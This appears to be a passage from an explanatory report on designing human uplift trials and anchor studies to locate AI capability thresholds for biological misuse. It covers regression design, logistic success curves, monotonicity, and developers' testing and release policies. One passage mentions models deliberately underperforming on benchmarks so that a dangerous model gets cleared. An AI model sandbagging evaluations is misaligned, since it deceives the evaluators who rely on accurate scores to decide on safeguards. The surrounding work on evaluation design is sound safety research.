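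Azriel objects that the dominance of bias comes from using ordinary least squares. If researchers draw their measurement points at random and give more weight to results from thinly sampled parts of the range, the fitted line approaches the best straight-line approximation over the whole range, and the bias becomes negligible beside the variance as the sample grows. This is correct but hardly helps with anchor studies, because there are only a handful of them and researchers can't draw models at random from a continuous range of scores. Even the best straight line also doesn't match the curve. In the example, the best line over the range from 20 to 100 is about 2.7 points too high at the threshold.

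Another approach is to protect against the worst curve within a set distance of a straight line. In *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (2025), Wiens works through a case with 40 possible measurement points. Placing half the observations at each end gives the smallest variance, 54 in the paper's units. An even spread over all 40 points raises the variance to 80 but reduces the worst squared bias from 20 to 1. Wiens describes a family of compromises between these two designs and proves that each has the smallest variance possible for its level of worst-case bias.

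One such compromise comes from Huber's 1975 work, which *Jittering and Clustering* (Wiens, 2023) describes and extends. It places more observations towards the ends of the range but leaves some in the middle. If bias and variance matter equally, four trials between 20 and 100 would go at scores of about 26, 43, 77 and 94. Under the bent curve, this design's average error over the range is 5.9 points, almost as low as that of the best two-score design, even though it was chosen without knowledge of the bend. Its error at the threshold is 5.4 points, compared with 4.0 for a tight cluster.

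### Checking the fit and measuring scatter

Trials at only two scores can't reveal a bend, since a straight line passes through any two points. The usual remedy is to add *centre points*, studies in the middle of the range. Moving two of the four wide trials to the centre gives scores of 20, 60, 60 and 100. If the line is straight, the average of the two end results should match the average of the two centre results, apart from chance differences.

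Trials this small are too noisy to detect the bend reliably. The bent curve would create a gap of 8 points between the two averages, but the standard error of that gap is also 8 points. Each trial would need about eight times as many participants to give an 80% chance of detecting the bend at the usual significance level. A team that saw no significant gap would therefore have little evidence that the line was straight.

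Centre points are useful even when the check is weak. The team can fit a curve with a bend instead of a line, and the estimate at 60 is then the average of the two trials there. That estimate has a standard error of 5.7 points and no bias from this kind of curvature. The slope still has a standard error of 0.14, much lower than the 0.40 of the narrow design. Fitting a straight line to the same four trials would also give an error of 5.7 points at the threshold, made up equally of bias and variance, so allowing for the bend doesn't increase the error in this case.

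Repeated studies at the same score, or *replicates*, also help estimate *σ*. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (2025) explains that the variation among replicates gives an unbiased estimate of the error variance whatever the true curve is. An estimate based on how far results lie from a fitted line can be biased, because a bend in the curve also pushes results away from the line.

For anchor studies, a replicate should be a different model with the same score, since a second trial on the same model would reveal nothing about scatter. Sampling error can be calculated from the number of participants, and any variation between replicates beyond that error gives an estimate of the scatter. With only two pairs of replicates the estimate is crude, and the true *σ* could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimated value.

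These uses of extra scores and repeats help explain why theoretically optimal designs are unpopular. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2026), in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, report that applied scientists dislike them because they depend on the true values of unknown parameters and often use very few dose levels. López-Fidalgo and Amo-Salas also found that practitioners wanted more levels. Their optimal designs for radiation film used only three, so they also worked out designs that space the levels in a regular sequence. It seems sensible to give up some efficiency for a chance to notice that the curve is wrong when the decision concerns weapons or critical infrastructure.

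### Averaging over several curves

A team can also write down several plausible curves and choose a design that works reasonably well for all of them. *Response-adaptive dose-finding under model uncertainty* (Bornkamp, Bretz and colleagues, 2011) does this for an asthma drug. The goal was to find the minimum effective dose, which was the smallest dose that improved a measure of lung function by 200 millilitres more than a placebo did. That dose corresponds to the crossing score.

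The five candidate curves had different shapes but broadly similar heights. The response was about 100 millilitres with no drug, and the greatest improvement within the dose range was about 300 millilitres. Yet the minimum effective dose was about 5 under one curve and 42 under another, in a range that ended at 50. Knowing the outcome at both ends of the range can therefore leave the crossing point almost completely unknown.

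Bornkamp and colleagues minimise the average logarithm of the estimated target dose's variance across the curves, weighting each curve by its probability. Using logarithms prevents a curve with a very large variance from dominating the result. *Optimal designs for dose response curves with common parameters* (2016) instead chooses the design with the highest average efficiency over a set of five or ten curves.

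An evaluator could do the same with a straight line, a curve that stays flat until a score of 50 and then climbs, and a curve that levels off early. Such a list offers no guarantee if none of its curves resembles the true one, but it doesn't have to contain the true curve exactly. When Bornkamp and colleagues simulated data from a straight line that was not among their candidates, their method still worked fairly well, apparently because other curves on the list could approximate it.

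### When to cluster and when to spread

The argument for clustering is that a study at the threshold measures the outcome there directly, without depending on the shape of the curve elsewhere. *A New Characterization of Elfving's Method for High Dimensional Computation* (Bartroff, 2011) notes that, for a polynomial of any degree, the best design for estimating the value at the centre of the range puts every observation at the centre. Other balanced designs do equally well if the curve is a straight line, but not once it may bend. Testing several models at the threshold would also show how much outcomes vary at the score where misclassification is most likely.

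Drug researchers who want to find one target dose concentrate their patients at a few doses. For a curve with a target dose of about 20, a good starting design in the simulations by Bornkamp and colleagues gave 35% of patients the placebo, 35% a dose of 20 and 22% a dose of 10. *Optimal designs for dose-finding experiments in toxicity studies* (2009) also describes a concentrated design, aimed at a single effective dose, which put 55% of observations at one intermediate dose and nearly all the rest at zero. In most of the cases examined, it was more efficient than five evenly spaced doses. An uplift trial already has an internet-only group that serves the same purpose as a placebo group, so the large placebo groups in these designs don't imply that evaluators should test many weak models.

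Clustering requires a good guess about where the threshold lies, however, and the guess of 60 in the example could easily be wrong. If a regulator later decided to act at a rise of 25 points instead of 15, the crossing score on the straight line would move to 80. Trials at 50 and 70 would then have a standard error of 8.9 points at the new crossing score, compared with 4.5 for trials at 20 and 100. Four trials at 60 would provide no estimate there at all. When nothing is known in advance, even methods built to find a threshold tend to begin with a spread. Coly, Druilhet and Azzaoui (2024), in *Efficient spatial designs for targeted regions or level set detection*, start one of their examples with four widely spaced points and only then concentrate on the boundary. (They assume almost no measurement error, which makes a few points far more informative than a few uplift trials.)

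Testing a spread of models is also the only way to show that the curve is flat, and one experiment suggests that it could be. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. The quality of the models' own output rose steadily with the computing power used to train them, but the quality of the work people produced with them hardly changed from one generation of models to the next. If a dangerous task behaved like that, benchmark scores for models alone would keep rising while the help people got from the models stayed the same, and there might be no crossing score.

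The pattern isn't universal. In an earlier experiment with 300 translators and 13 models, Merali (2024) found that ten times as much training compute raised the grade of the finished translations by 0.18 standard deviations. Both experiments show that researchers can spread a human trial over many models when the tasks are short. Tasks in the later experiment took about 26 minutes on average, compared with eight weeks for the Active Site trial.

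Clustering is better when a decision concerns models near one known score and nobody needs the slope. It also works when the slope is already known from other evidence. If earlier evidence had shown that the slope was 0.5 near the threshold, four trials at 60 would estimate the crossing score with a standard error of 8 points, and no other design of that size would do better. Spreading is better when the crossing score is uncertain, when the threshold may change, or when later models will fall at many different scores. But the curve must be nearly straight over the range covered, or the budget must allow enough studies to fit its curvature.

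How far to spread the studies depends on how much curvature is plausible. For balanced pairs of studies at a distance *d* from the threshold, a curvature *c* produces a bias of *cd²*, while the standard error is *σ/√k*. With the figures used here, the two are equal when *d* is about 28, and the bias is half the standard error when *d* is 20. Larger trials should sit closer to the threshold if the team still fits a straight line. With four times as many participants and no scatter, the distance at which bias is half the standard error falls from 20 to about 14. The slope would still be more precise than before, because the gain in each result's precision outweighs the loss from the narrower spread.

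Two models at a score of 40 and two at 80 are therefore a reasonable choice for the invented example. The slope is clear enough to give a finite interval for the crossing score, and the bent curve would move the estimate only from 60 to 56. If the line is straight, the 95% interval still runs from about 35 to 85. Trials of this size can't provide both a narrow interval for the crossing score and a reliable check for a bend, however well the team chooses its models.

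## What changes when the outcome is success or failure?

The straight-line calculations used the same standard error for every trial, regardless of its model's score. That doesn't hold when researchers count how many people succeed, because a trial in which nearly everyone fails provides much less information about the curve than one with mixed results.

Success rates can't leave the range from 0% to 100%, so they tend to follow an S-shaped curve. The usual choice is the *logistic* curve, which is a straight line when success is expressed in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A success rate of 20% means one success for every four failures, so its log-odds are ln(1/4), or −1.39. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0. If *p* is the success rate and *s* the proxy score, then

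**ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bs**

In a steeper, S-shaped version of the invented example, 20% of people with AI still succeed when the model scores 60, but each additional point adds 0.1 to the log-odds of success, so the success rate reaches 50% at a score of about 74. As before, we assume for now that there is no between-model scatter.

### Information from one participant

If *n* people use a model and each succeeds with probability *p*, the standard error of the observed success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). On a logistic curve, a small change in log-odds changes the success rate by p(1 − p) times as much. Dividing the standard error by p(1 − p) therefore converts it into log-odds:

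**standard error in log-odds = 1 / √(n × p(1 − p))**

Each participant contributes p(1 − p) of information about the curve's height at that score, where p is the success rate. This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.16 at 20% and 0.048 at 5%. A study with 5% success therefore needs more than five times as many participants as one with 50% success to estimate the curve's height with the same precision.

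This may seem odd because a rate near zero has a smaller standard error in percentage points. The table shows both effects for a study with 100 people using AI. Its last column assumes the slope is known.

| Success rate | Score | Standard error of the rate | Change in rate per score point | Standard error of the curve's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 2.2 points | 0.5 points | 4.6 score points |
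| 20% | 60 | 4.0 points | 1.6 points | 2.5 score points |
| 50% | 74 | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 2.0 score points |
| 80% | 88 | 4.0 points | 1.6 points | 2.5 score points |

At 5% the rate is known to within a few points, but the curve is so flat there that a small error in the rate corresponds to a large error in the score. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) suggests as a general guide that informative experiments have success rates between 15% and 85%. In the example, that means scores from about 57 to 91.

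### The two best scores for the whole curve

The curve has two unknowns, its position and its slope. A D-optimal design estimates both together, and for a logistic curve it needs only two scores. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2006) reviews a proof that for any design with more scores, there is a two-score design at least as good by the D-optimality criterion.

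Cui (2022), in *D-Optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies*, derives the best pair. With half the participants at each score, the quantity to maximise is proportional to

**p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) × (s₁ − s₂)²**

The first two factors are the information from each participant, which favours scores near the middle of the curve. The last is the squared distance between the scores, and it favours the extremes because two distant points fix a slope better than two close ones. (An equal split is best because the full expression also contains the product of the two groups' shares, which is largest when each is a half.)

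By symmetry, the best pair lies at log-odds of +η and −η, so finding it means maximising η × p(1 − p), where *p* is the success rate at +η. This product is 0.197 when η is 1, 0.210 when η is 2 and 0.136 when η is 3. Setting its derivative to zero gives η(2p − 1) = 1, so η = 1.5434. The corresponding success rates are about 18% and 82%.

In the example, a distance of 1.5434 in log-odds is 15.4 score points, so the best scores are about 58 and 89. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, sums up the rule as "bracket the steep part of the curve". A design with one study every ten points from 20 to 90 would be 72% as efficient. Half its participants would go to the four weakest models, which all have success rates below 10%.

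There may be no model that scores 89. Atkinson and Woods note that when the range is limited, the best design may use one end of the range and one score inside it. If the strongest available model scores 80, the formula assigns half the participants to that model and half to one that scores about 54, where 12% succeed. The lower score moves down to keep some distance between the two. This design is still 90% efficient.

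If the strongest model scores only 65, the best model to pair with it scores about 43, where just over 4% succeed. Efficiency falls to 46%, so the evaluators would need more than twice as many participants. They might do better to wait for a stronger model if they can delay the decision.

### Locating one success rate

Evaluators may care about only one point on the curve, such as the score at which 20% succeed. Researchers in other fields often have the same aim. *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem* (2008) describes experiments designed to find a single value, such as the dose that kills half the animals or the highest dose that patients tolerate, often with a few dozen trials or fewer.

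For any target rate between about 8% and 92%, giving every AI user a model at the target score produces the most precise estimate of the log-odds there. Suppose 128 people use AI, as in four trials with 32 people per group, and all of their models score 60. The standard error of the log-odds at that score is then 0.22. If the slope were known to be 0.1, the crossing score would have a standard error of 2.2 points.

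But the slope usually isn't known. As with a straight line, we can't estimate it from participants at a single score, because one success rate fixes only a + 60b. If 12% succeeded instead of 20%, the crossing score would be 63 with a slope of 0.2 but 72 with a slope of 0.05.

Placing half of the 128 people at 58 and half at 89 raises the standard error of the crossing score from 2.2 points to 3.1, but the estimate no longer relies on a known slope. The same data estimate the slope as 0.1 with a standard error of 0.015. This split seems better unless earlier studies have already measured the slope well.

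For more extreme targets, even the best design for a single rate uses two scores. Khuri and colleagues calculate that, to find the dose at which 95% respond, 91% of observations should go where the response rate is about 92% and the other 9% where it is about 8%. The curve is so flat at the target that measuring nearby and extrapolating is slightly better. By symmetry, if the decision threshold were 5% success, most participants would use a model with about 8% success and a few would use one with about 92%.

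### Studies at the floor

Suppose 32 people use a model that scores 30, and none of them succeeds. Evaluators could be fairly confident that the true success rate with that model is below the 20% threshold, because if it were above about 9%, 32 failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

The study provides very little information about where the curve starts to rise. If the slope is 0.1, the result implies that the crossing score is above about 39 but sets no upper limit. Zero successes in 32 attempts would occur 67% of the time if the crossing score were 60 and 95% of the time if it were 80, so the result barely distinguishes between them. If the slope is unknown, the lower limit is also weaker, because with a slope of 0.3 the curve could cross the threshold at a score of 33.

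Testing the same 32 people with a model that scores 60 would distinguish those two cases much better. On average, they would produce about six successes if the crossing score were 60 and about one if it were 80.

The Active Site trial shows how much a floor effect can reduce the information a study provides. Success on the core tasks was much rarer than Hong and colleagues had planned for. In a separate survey, biology experts and experienced forecasters had also predicted higher rates, 12% without AI and 27% with it. The low success rates made the variance of the estimated log odds ratio about 3.4 times what the planned rates would have given. Reaching the planned precision would have taken roughly 520 participants instead of 153. Even an odds ratio of 3 would have been missed about a quarter of the time.

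The trial still supports an upper limit on the success rate with AI, since the 95% interval ends at about 13%, below the 20% threshold in the invented example. A regulator with that threshold could have used the trial to classify mid-2025 models under those conditions, but not to estimate how much better a model would have to be to cross the threshold.

The cell culture task was far more informative because more than half of each group succeeded. The standard error of its log odds ratio was about half as large, with the same 153 people. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard for novices, so guesses about difficulty can be wrong in either direction. They suggest larger pilot studies to estimate baseline success rates, or longer trials to give people more time to finish.

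Evaluators can also recover information by counting partial progress, since more people reach the early steps of a task than complete it. But the steps have to be early enough. The trial registered an intermediate milestone for each task in advance, and most of these came so late that they did little to separate people who had made substantial progress from those who had made almost none. Evaluators who count early steps also need other evidence of how reaching them relates to completing the dangerous task.

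### When some people succeed without AI

The plain logistic curve implies that fewer than 5% of people succeed with a model that scores below 44, although 5% manage with the internet alone. A more realistic curve starts at the control rate. If *c* is the control rate and *g* is a logistic curve, the success rate with AI is

**p = c + (1 − c)g**

Atkinson and Woods give the general rule that information equals the square of the change in success rate per unit of log-odds, divided by the variance p(1 − p). Here the log-odds are those of *g*, so the information is (1 − c)²g²(1 − g)² / [p(1 − p)].

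Some successes would have happened anyway, and these make up a large share of the total when success is rare. With a known control rate of 5%, the information from each participant falls from 0.160 to 0.100 at 20% success, from 0.090 to 0.025 at 10%, and almost to zero close to 5%. At 50% success, it falls only from 0.250 to 0.224.

When the control rate is above zero, the best studies therefore use stronger models. If the curve still passes through 20% at a score of 60 and *g* still has a slope of 0.1, the best two scores rise from 58 and 89 to about 65 and 94, where the success rates are 27% and 85%.

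In practice researchers also have to measure the control rate, which takes participants away from the groups with AI. *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* (2025), a case study in toxicology, reserves a fixed share of the design for the control group. The total information is then the average of the information from a control participant and from a participant in the other groups, weighted by each group's share of the design. In a trial with two equal groups, only half the recruits use a model, so the 0.100 at 20% success becomes 0.050 per person recruited.

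*Optimal designs for dose-finding experiments in toxicity studies* proves that if the best design for estimating the dose with a given excess risk uses only two doses, one of them zero, the other is the target dose. If the outcome rate is 5% in the control group and 20% in the other group, the difference in percentage points has the smallest standard error with about 35% of participants in the control group, because results vary less there. This lowers the variance by only 8% compared with equal groups.

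### Designs that need the answer first

Calculating the best scores in the example, 58 and 89, required knowing the curve in advance. Statisticians call such a design *locally optimal*, meaning that it is best for one particular guess at the unknown curve. With success rates, the D-optimal design depends on the curve because the most informative scores depend on where it rises and how steeply, whereas with a straight line and constant error the design didn't depend on the line's height or slope.

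Atkinson and Woods calculate how much efficiency is lost when the guessed slope is wrong but the position of the 50% point is right. Efficiency is 75% if the guess is twice the true slope, which places the two studies too close together, and 58% if it is half the true slope, which places them too far apart. It falls to 42% if the guess is four times too steep and to 5.7% if it is four times too shallow, in which case the experiment would need more than 17 times as many participants. It is safer to overestimate the slope, because studies placed too close to the middle still have mixed results, while those placed too far out produce almost only failures or almost only successes.

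The choice of S-shaped curve matters too, though usually less. The *probit* curve, which comes from the normal distribution, looks much like the logistic, but Cui's 2022 paper finds that the best two studies for it are at the scores where the success rates are about 13% and 87%. If a probit curve passed through 20% at a score of 60 and 50% at 74, the best scores would be about 55 and 93. For an experiment on sea urchin embryos, Cui's textbook gives best concentrations of 148 and 302 micromolar with a logistic curve, and 169 and 334 with an asymmetric one.

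One remedy is to replace the single guess with a range of candidate curves, assign them probabilities, and average each design's performance over them. These probabilities are called a *prior*. *Optimal Bayesian design applied to logistic regression experiments*, a 1989 paper, proposed this because the best design for one guess may be inefficient even for values close to it. The averaging works as it did for the asthma drug, but the candidate curves now differ in position and slope instead of shape, and the evaluator compares designs by D-optimality.

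Khuri and colleagues show that the best design needs more points as the prior widens. When the curve is nearly known, the best design still has two points. With moderate uncertainty it has three, and with wide uncertainty it has as many as eight, with almost equal numbers of observations at each. Uncertainty about the curve's position affects the design much more than uncertainty about its slope.

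On the scale of the invented example, their three-point case makes the 50% point equally likely to be anywhere from 59 to 89, and the slope anywhere from 0.033 to 0.167. The best design then puts 39% of participants at a score of 54, 22% at 74 and 39% at 94. The table compares this design with the two-point design, including for some errors slightly larger than the prior allows. Changes in slope leave the 50% point unchanged.

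| True curve | Efficiency with scores of 58 and 89 | Efficiency with scores of 54, 74 and 94 |
|---|---|---|
| As guessed | 100% | 95% |
| Half as steep | 75% | 79% |
| Twice as steep | 58% | 56% |
| 20 points higher on the score scale | 56% | 64% |
| Twice as steep and 20 points higher | 18% | 37% |

The three-point design loses 5% in efficiency when the guess is right and doubles the efficiency in the worst of these cases. It also allows a rough check on the curve's shape, which two points can't provide. In a more complicated problem with three experimental variables, Atkinson and Woods found that a Bayesian design beat a standard one for about 85% of the curves they drew from the prior. For half of the curves, the Bayesian design was at least 1.75 times as efficient.

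Evaluators may be reluctant to put probabilities on a curve that nobody has measured. Biedermann and Dette (2005), in *Numerical Construction of Parameter Maximin D-Optimal Designs for Binary Response Models*, need only a range of possible positions and slopes, and choose the two-point design with the highest worst-case efficiency over that range. For a logistic curve and a fairly narrow range, this design is close to the locally optimal design for the middle of the range. If the 50% point in the example is known to within about 6 points and the slope lies between 0.08 and 0.12, the two designs differ by less than half a score point. Atkinson and Woods object that such designs can give too much weight to unlikely curves at the edge of the range.

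A range that narrow is hard to justify before any anchor study has been done. Hong and colleagues' planning figures were wrong by a factor of almost eight for the group with AI, even though they already had the models. Three or more scores are therefore a better starting point than the two-point optimum. *Optimal one and two-stage designs for the logistic regression model* calls standard one-stage designs "unsatisfactory in practice" and recommends using the first results to place the remaining observations.

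The Bayesian calculation also works when evaluators can only choose scores that existing models have. With ten accessible models and three equal studies, there are only 120 combinations, and a computer can quickly calculate the average for each. An evaluator who doubts the prior can repeat the calculation with a wider one and check whether it still selects the same models.

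## Is it enough to test the newest and strongest model?

The simplest alternative to a design with several scores is to test only the strongest model available. This can be enough if harm potential never falls as the proxy score rises, an assumption known as *monotonicity*. Suppose a study of a model with score *s′* shows that its outcome is at most *U*, allowing for chance. If *U* is below the decision threshold *T*, then for any lower score *s*

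**f(s) ≤ f(s′) ≤ U < T**

If a study of the strongest model convincingly finds no dangerous effect (a *null result*), we can therefore infer that weaker models don't have that effect either. We don't need to estimate a slope or decide whether the trend is linear.

Assigning all the AI users to one model also makes a null result more convincing. In the S-shaped version of the invented example, where the crossing score is 60, about 8% of users succeed if the strongest model scores 50. With all 128 AI users on that model, a typical result would be 11 successes, with a 95% interval that ends at about 15%. The team could then clear that model and every model that scores below it. If the users were split equally among four trials, a typical result for the 32 users on that model would be 3 successes. The interval would reach 25%, so the team couldn't clear any model.

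If the study instead shows that the strongest model is over the threshold, weaker models could still be above or below it. The team that tested only models scoring 80 or more faced the same uncertainty.

### Clearing a model by comparison

Developers already use this reasoning to avoid in-depth tests. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a *relative capability assessment*, a developer compares a new model's scores with those of a model it has already evaluated. The new model passes if it scores below a model that was safe enough to release without safeguards. It also passes if it performs about as well as a model that needed safeguards, provided the developer applies the same safeguards to it. The comparison takes only days because it relies mostly on automated benchmarks.

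The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the same prompting methods for both models, checking that test questions haven't leaked into the training data, and finding out whether a low score comes from refusals or deliberate underperformance. The last check is especially important here because a score that is too low could lead evaluators to clear a dangerous model.

Monotonicity gives no assurance about a model that scores higher than every model tested. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a modest gain may be acceptable far from the threshold, but that even a small gain could matter close to it. This is sensible, but developers can only apply it if they know roughly where the threshold falls on the benchmark. A null result on the strongest model shows only that the threshold is somewhere above that model's score.

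Small gains can also add up. Suppose a trial clears a model that scores 50, and the developer then releases models that score 53, 56, 59 and 62 without new trials because each is only 3 points above the one before. The fourth is past the crossing score of 60. The developer can avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a trial.

### How the argument can fail

The usefulness of a null result depends on how large an effect it can rule out. In the Active Site trial, the 95% interval for the difference in core-task completion extends to about 7 percentage points in favour of AI, which excludes the 15-point rise in the invented example but not a doubling of the success rate. A regulator who considered a doubling dangerous couldn't use the trial to clear a model. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices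 in molecular biology?* suitably limits its conclusion to "some confidence there was not a large effect".

Results also depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues found large gains on computer-based problems with some of the same models, so the laboratory result doesn't rule out gains from those models on other kinds of work.

Null results can also become outdated. A trial's result depends on both what the model can do and how well people use it, and the METR essay notes that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. A model that passed in June could therefore give people more help by December, even if its developer never changed it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests allowing for such improvements or treating results as valid for a limited time.

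Scatter between models is a more basic problem, because monotonicity applies to the average model at each score. In the straight-line version of the invented example, suppose models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A trial finds, with perfect precision, that a model scoring 60 raises the success rate by 10 points, 5 less than the average for its score. Someone relying on monotonicity would then clear an untested model that scores 58. But the average rise at 58 is 14 points, so that model has a 42% chance of exceeding the 15-point threshold.

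There may not be a single strongest model. If one model scores 60 on planning and 40 on troubleshooting, and another scores the reverse, a null result for one doesn't clear the other. A more cautious rule would clear a model without its own study only if it scores no higher than a tested model on every relevant benchmark.

Even that rule could miss an ability that the benchmarks don't cover. The Frontier Model Forum says, for example, that a new type of input or output that makes a model more useful in a biology laboratory could justify thorough testing, even if the model scores below the frontier. It also says developers may exempt models trained with little computing power, but not models with specialised capabilities, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

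Clearing each model separately also doesn't clear a combination of them. One might be good at generating ideas and another at working out the details, so together they could overcome obstacles that neither could alone.

### What a weaker model adds

Even a sound null result on the strongest model may no longer be enough once the next model is released. To judge how close a later model is likely to be to the threshold, evaluators also need the slope of the curve, which requires testing a second model.

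A weaker model doesn't always provide that information. If the strongest model scores 50, a team could split the 128 AI users between it and an older model that scores 40. Only about 3% of people succeed with the older model, so half the study would produce very few successes. The slope is 0.1 and its estimate would have a standard error of 0.083, so the team would barely learn whether the curve rises. The 95% interval for the stronger model would typically end at about 17%, instead of 15% without the split, so testing only the strongest model is hard to beat in this case.

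Testing only the strongest model works much worse once that model is well over the 20% threshold. Suppose it scores 75 and 53% of its users succeed. Testing all 128 people with it would leave no doubt that it is dangerous, but if the slope could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2, the crossing score could still lie between about 45 and 68. Moving half the people to an older model that scores 55, where 13% succeed, would give an estimate of the crossing score with a standard error of just under 3 points. The other half would typically produce 34 successes out of 64, a rate still well above 20%. The developer would then have a much better idea of which older models also need stronger safeguards.

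A suitable older model may not exist, or its developer may have retired it. A developer could instead use a *checkpoint*, a copy of a model saved partway through training. A training run passes through many levels of ability, so checkpoints are researchers' best way to get a model with roughly the score they want. But an early checkpoint may be hard for people to use because it hasn't had the later training that makes a model follow instructions. Checkpoints of one model also share much of their training, so comparing them reveals little about the scatter between independently developed models.

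Checkpoints can also save time before a release. According to Frontier Model Forum, some developers are exploring testing a late checkpoint in depth, then running automated tests to check that the finished model hasn't changed too much. Its 2025 report says that these methods aren't yet reliable, so developers make conservative assumptions about later gains. In the straight-line example, uplift rises by half a percentage point per score point, so a finished model that scores 4 points above its checkpoint should have about 2 percentage points more uplift. If the trial put the checkpoint's uplift at no more than 12 points, the finished model's uplift would probably stay below 15, leaving aside scatter around the line.

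### Trials are slower than releases

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in the METR essay that developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5, which scored higher on the VCT than any Claude model in the trial, so monotonicity no longer justified extending the null result to the newest models.

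Because of this mismatch, Righetti proposes running trials on their own schedule, about twice a year at first and more often later. Each trial would test several models together, which is more efficient than a separate trial for each release. Righetti argues that regular trials have become necessary because models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so developers can no longer cite below-expert scores as evidence of low risk.

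The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that realistic attack simulations may not be feasible, or even informative, for every model. Developers could instead run them periodically to assess the risk from AI models as a whole, then apply the findings to representative models.

Righetti suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, in which researchers keep recruiting people and observe how they perform as new models come out. To separate the results by model, researchers would have to assign each new participant to one fixed model. They would also have to keep recruiting an internet-only group, because online resources and people's skills change over time.

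Even then, each model would get few participants. Four launches in eight weeks is one every two weeks, so if ten newcomers a week used AI, all with the latest model, each model would have about 20 users before the next one arrived. At a 5% success rate, about one of them would succeed. A continuous trial would therefore need either an easier task or a curve that combines the results from successive models.

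Righetti's proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after release. It also assumes that misuse is unlikely enough for a few months of elevated risk to be tolerable, and that the next trial isn't too far away. Developers also need to have the safeguards ready in advance. Righetti estimates that teams of engineers took months to build recent filters for dangerous weapons requests, so a developer that started only after a bad result could leave a dangerous model available for months.

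Frontier Model Forum adds that being able to change a model after deployment mainly helps with risks that grow gradually, since a sudden catastrophe may come without warning. Some risks also arise before release, for example if a model can act autonomously or sophisticated attackers steal its weights. A trial scheduled around the release date would be too late for these risks.

A developer can also hold back the release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. A pause of several months could leave enough time to run a trial on the model before release, when a bad result would be easiest to act on.

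### Aiming at the scores of future models

Because results arrive late, evaluators should consider how models will score by then. Suppose the strongest model in the invented example scores 50, the top score rises by one point a month, and a study's results arrive a year after researchers choose its models. The strongest model at that point will score 62, so a null result for a model that scored 50 won't apply to it.

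Researchers can shorten this gap by choosing the models last. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, although participants spent only eight weeks in the laboratory. Much of the work was designing and piloting tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting people, and none of that depends on the choice of model. If researchers chose the models four months before reporting, the frontier would move only 4 points in the meantime. They would then have to stick with those models, even if better ones came out during the study.

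Developers can get earlier evidence about future capabilities by testing models they haven't released. The Frontier Model Forum also describes versions made only for assessment, with fewer safety restrictions and sometimes extra training in the capabilities of concern. Such a version could stand in for a later model, although the extra training might improve a narrower set of skills than a new generation of models would.

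Evaluators can cover the remaining gap with a safety margin. On the straight line, a gain of one score point a month raises uplift by half a percentage point a month, or 3 percentage points over six months. If the next trial will report in six months, the current trial's upper limit should be below 12 percentage points instead of 15. Calculating this margin requires an estimate of the slope.

Anthropic's first safety policy included a buffer of this kind, meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy updates page that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one area to establish the buffer. Its methods didn't allow confident predictions about the effect of scaling, so it relied on past observations and rough estimates. A curve with several anchors would have given those estimates a firmer basis.

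### When developers have to test again

Anthropic originally set a three-month interval between evaluations. It missed one deadline by three days because its teams were still improving their methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires a comprehensive assessment if a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that had such an assessment. A model qualifies after either a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that counts both computing power and better training methods, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. The official responsible for the policy can also order an assessment. Otherwise, the policy requires no further testing.

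Comparing each model with the last fully assessed model prevents small gains from accumulating unnoticed. But the fourfold rule applies equally to models far from the threshold and just below it. If the last fully assessed model was close to the threshold, a threefold increase could be enough to cross it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, has no such multiplier. It calls for a risk report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models and some used only internally. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. It has 30 days to do the same for certain internal models that pose significantly greater risks.

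The timing rules in the 2026 policy concern published analysis. The reports must include capability evaluations, but no particular score or date requires a new uplift trial. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. This flexibility lets Anthropic put costly studies where they seem most useful, but it also lets Anthropic replace a trial with a weaker comparison without breaking any rule that outsiders could point to.

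Frontier Model Forum mentions triggers based on elapsed time or a set gain in performance as an option for developers in general. A developer could calculate the size of that gain from the last trial and an estimated curve. If the trial's upper limit was 12 points of uplift, the threshold is 15, and uplift rises by 0.5 points for each point of score, a new study is due before the score rises by 6 points. With an upper limit of 5 points, the developer could wait for a gain of 20, provided that the line stays straight and scatter is small.

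### Reusing an old trial

Existing data can help show, more cheaply, whether an old null result still applies. Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the Active Site trial. They focused on the DNA assembly task, which began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer.

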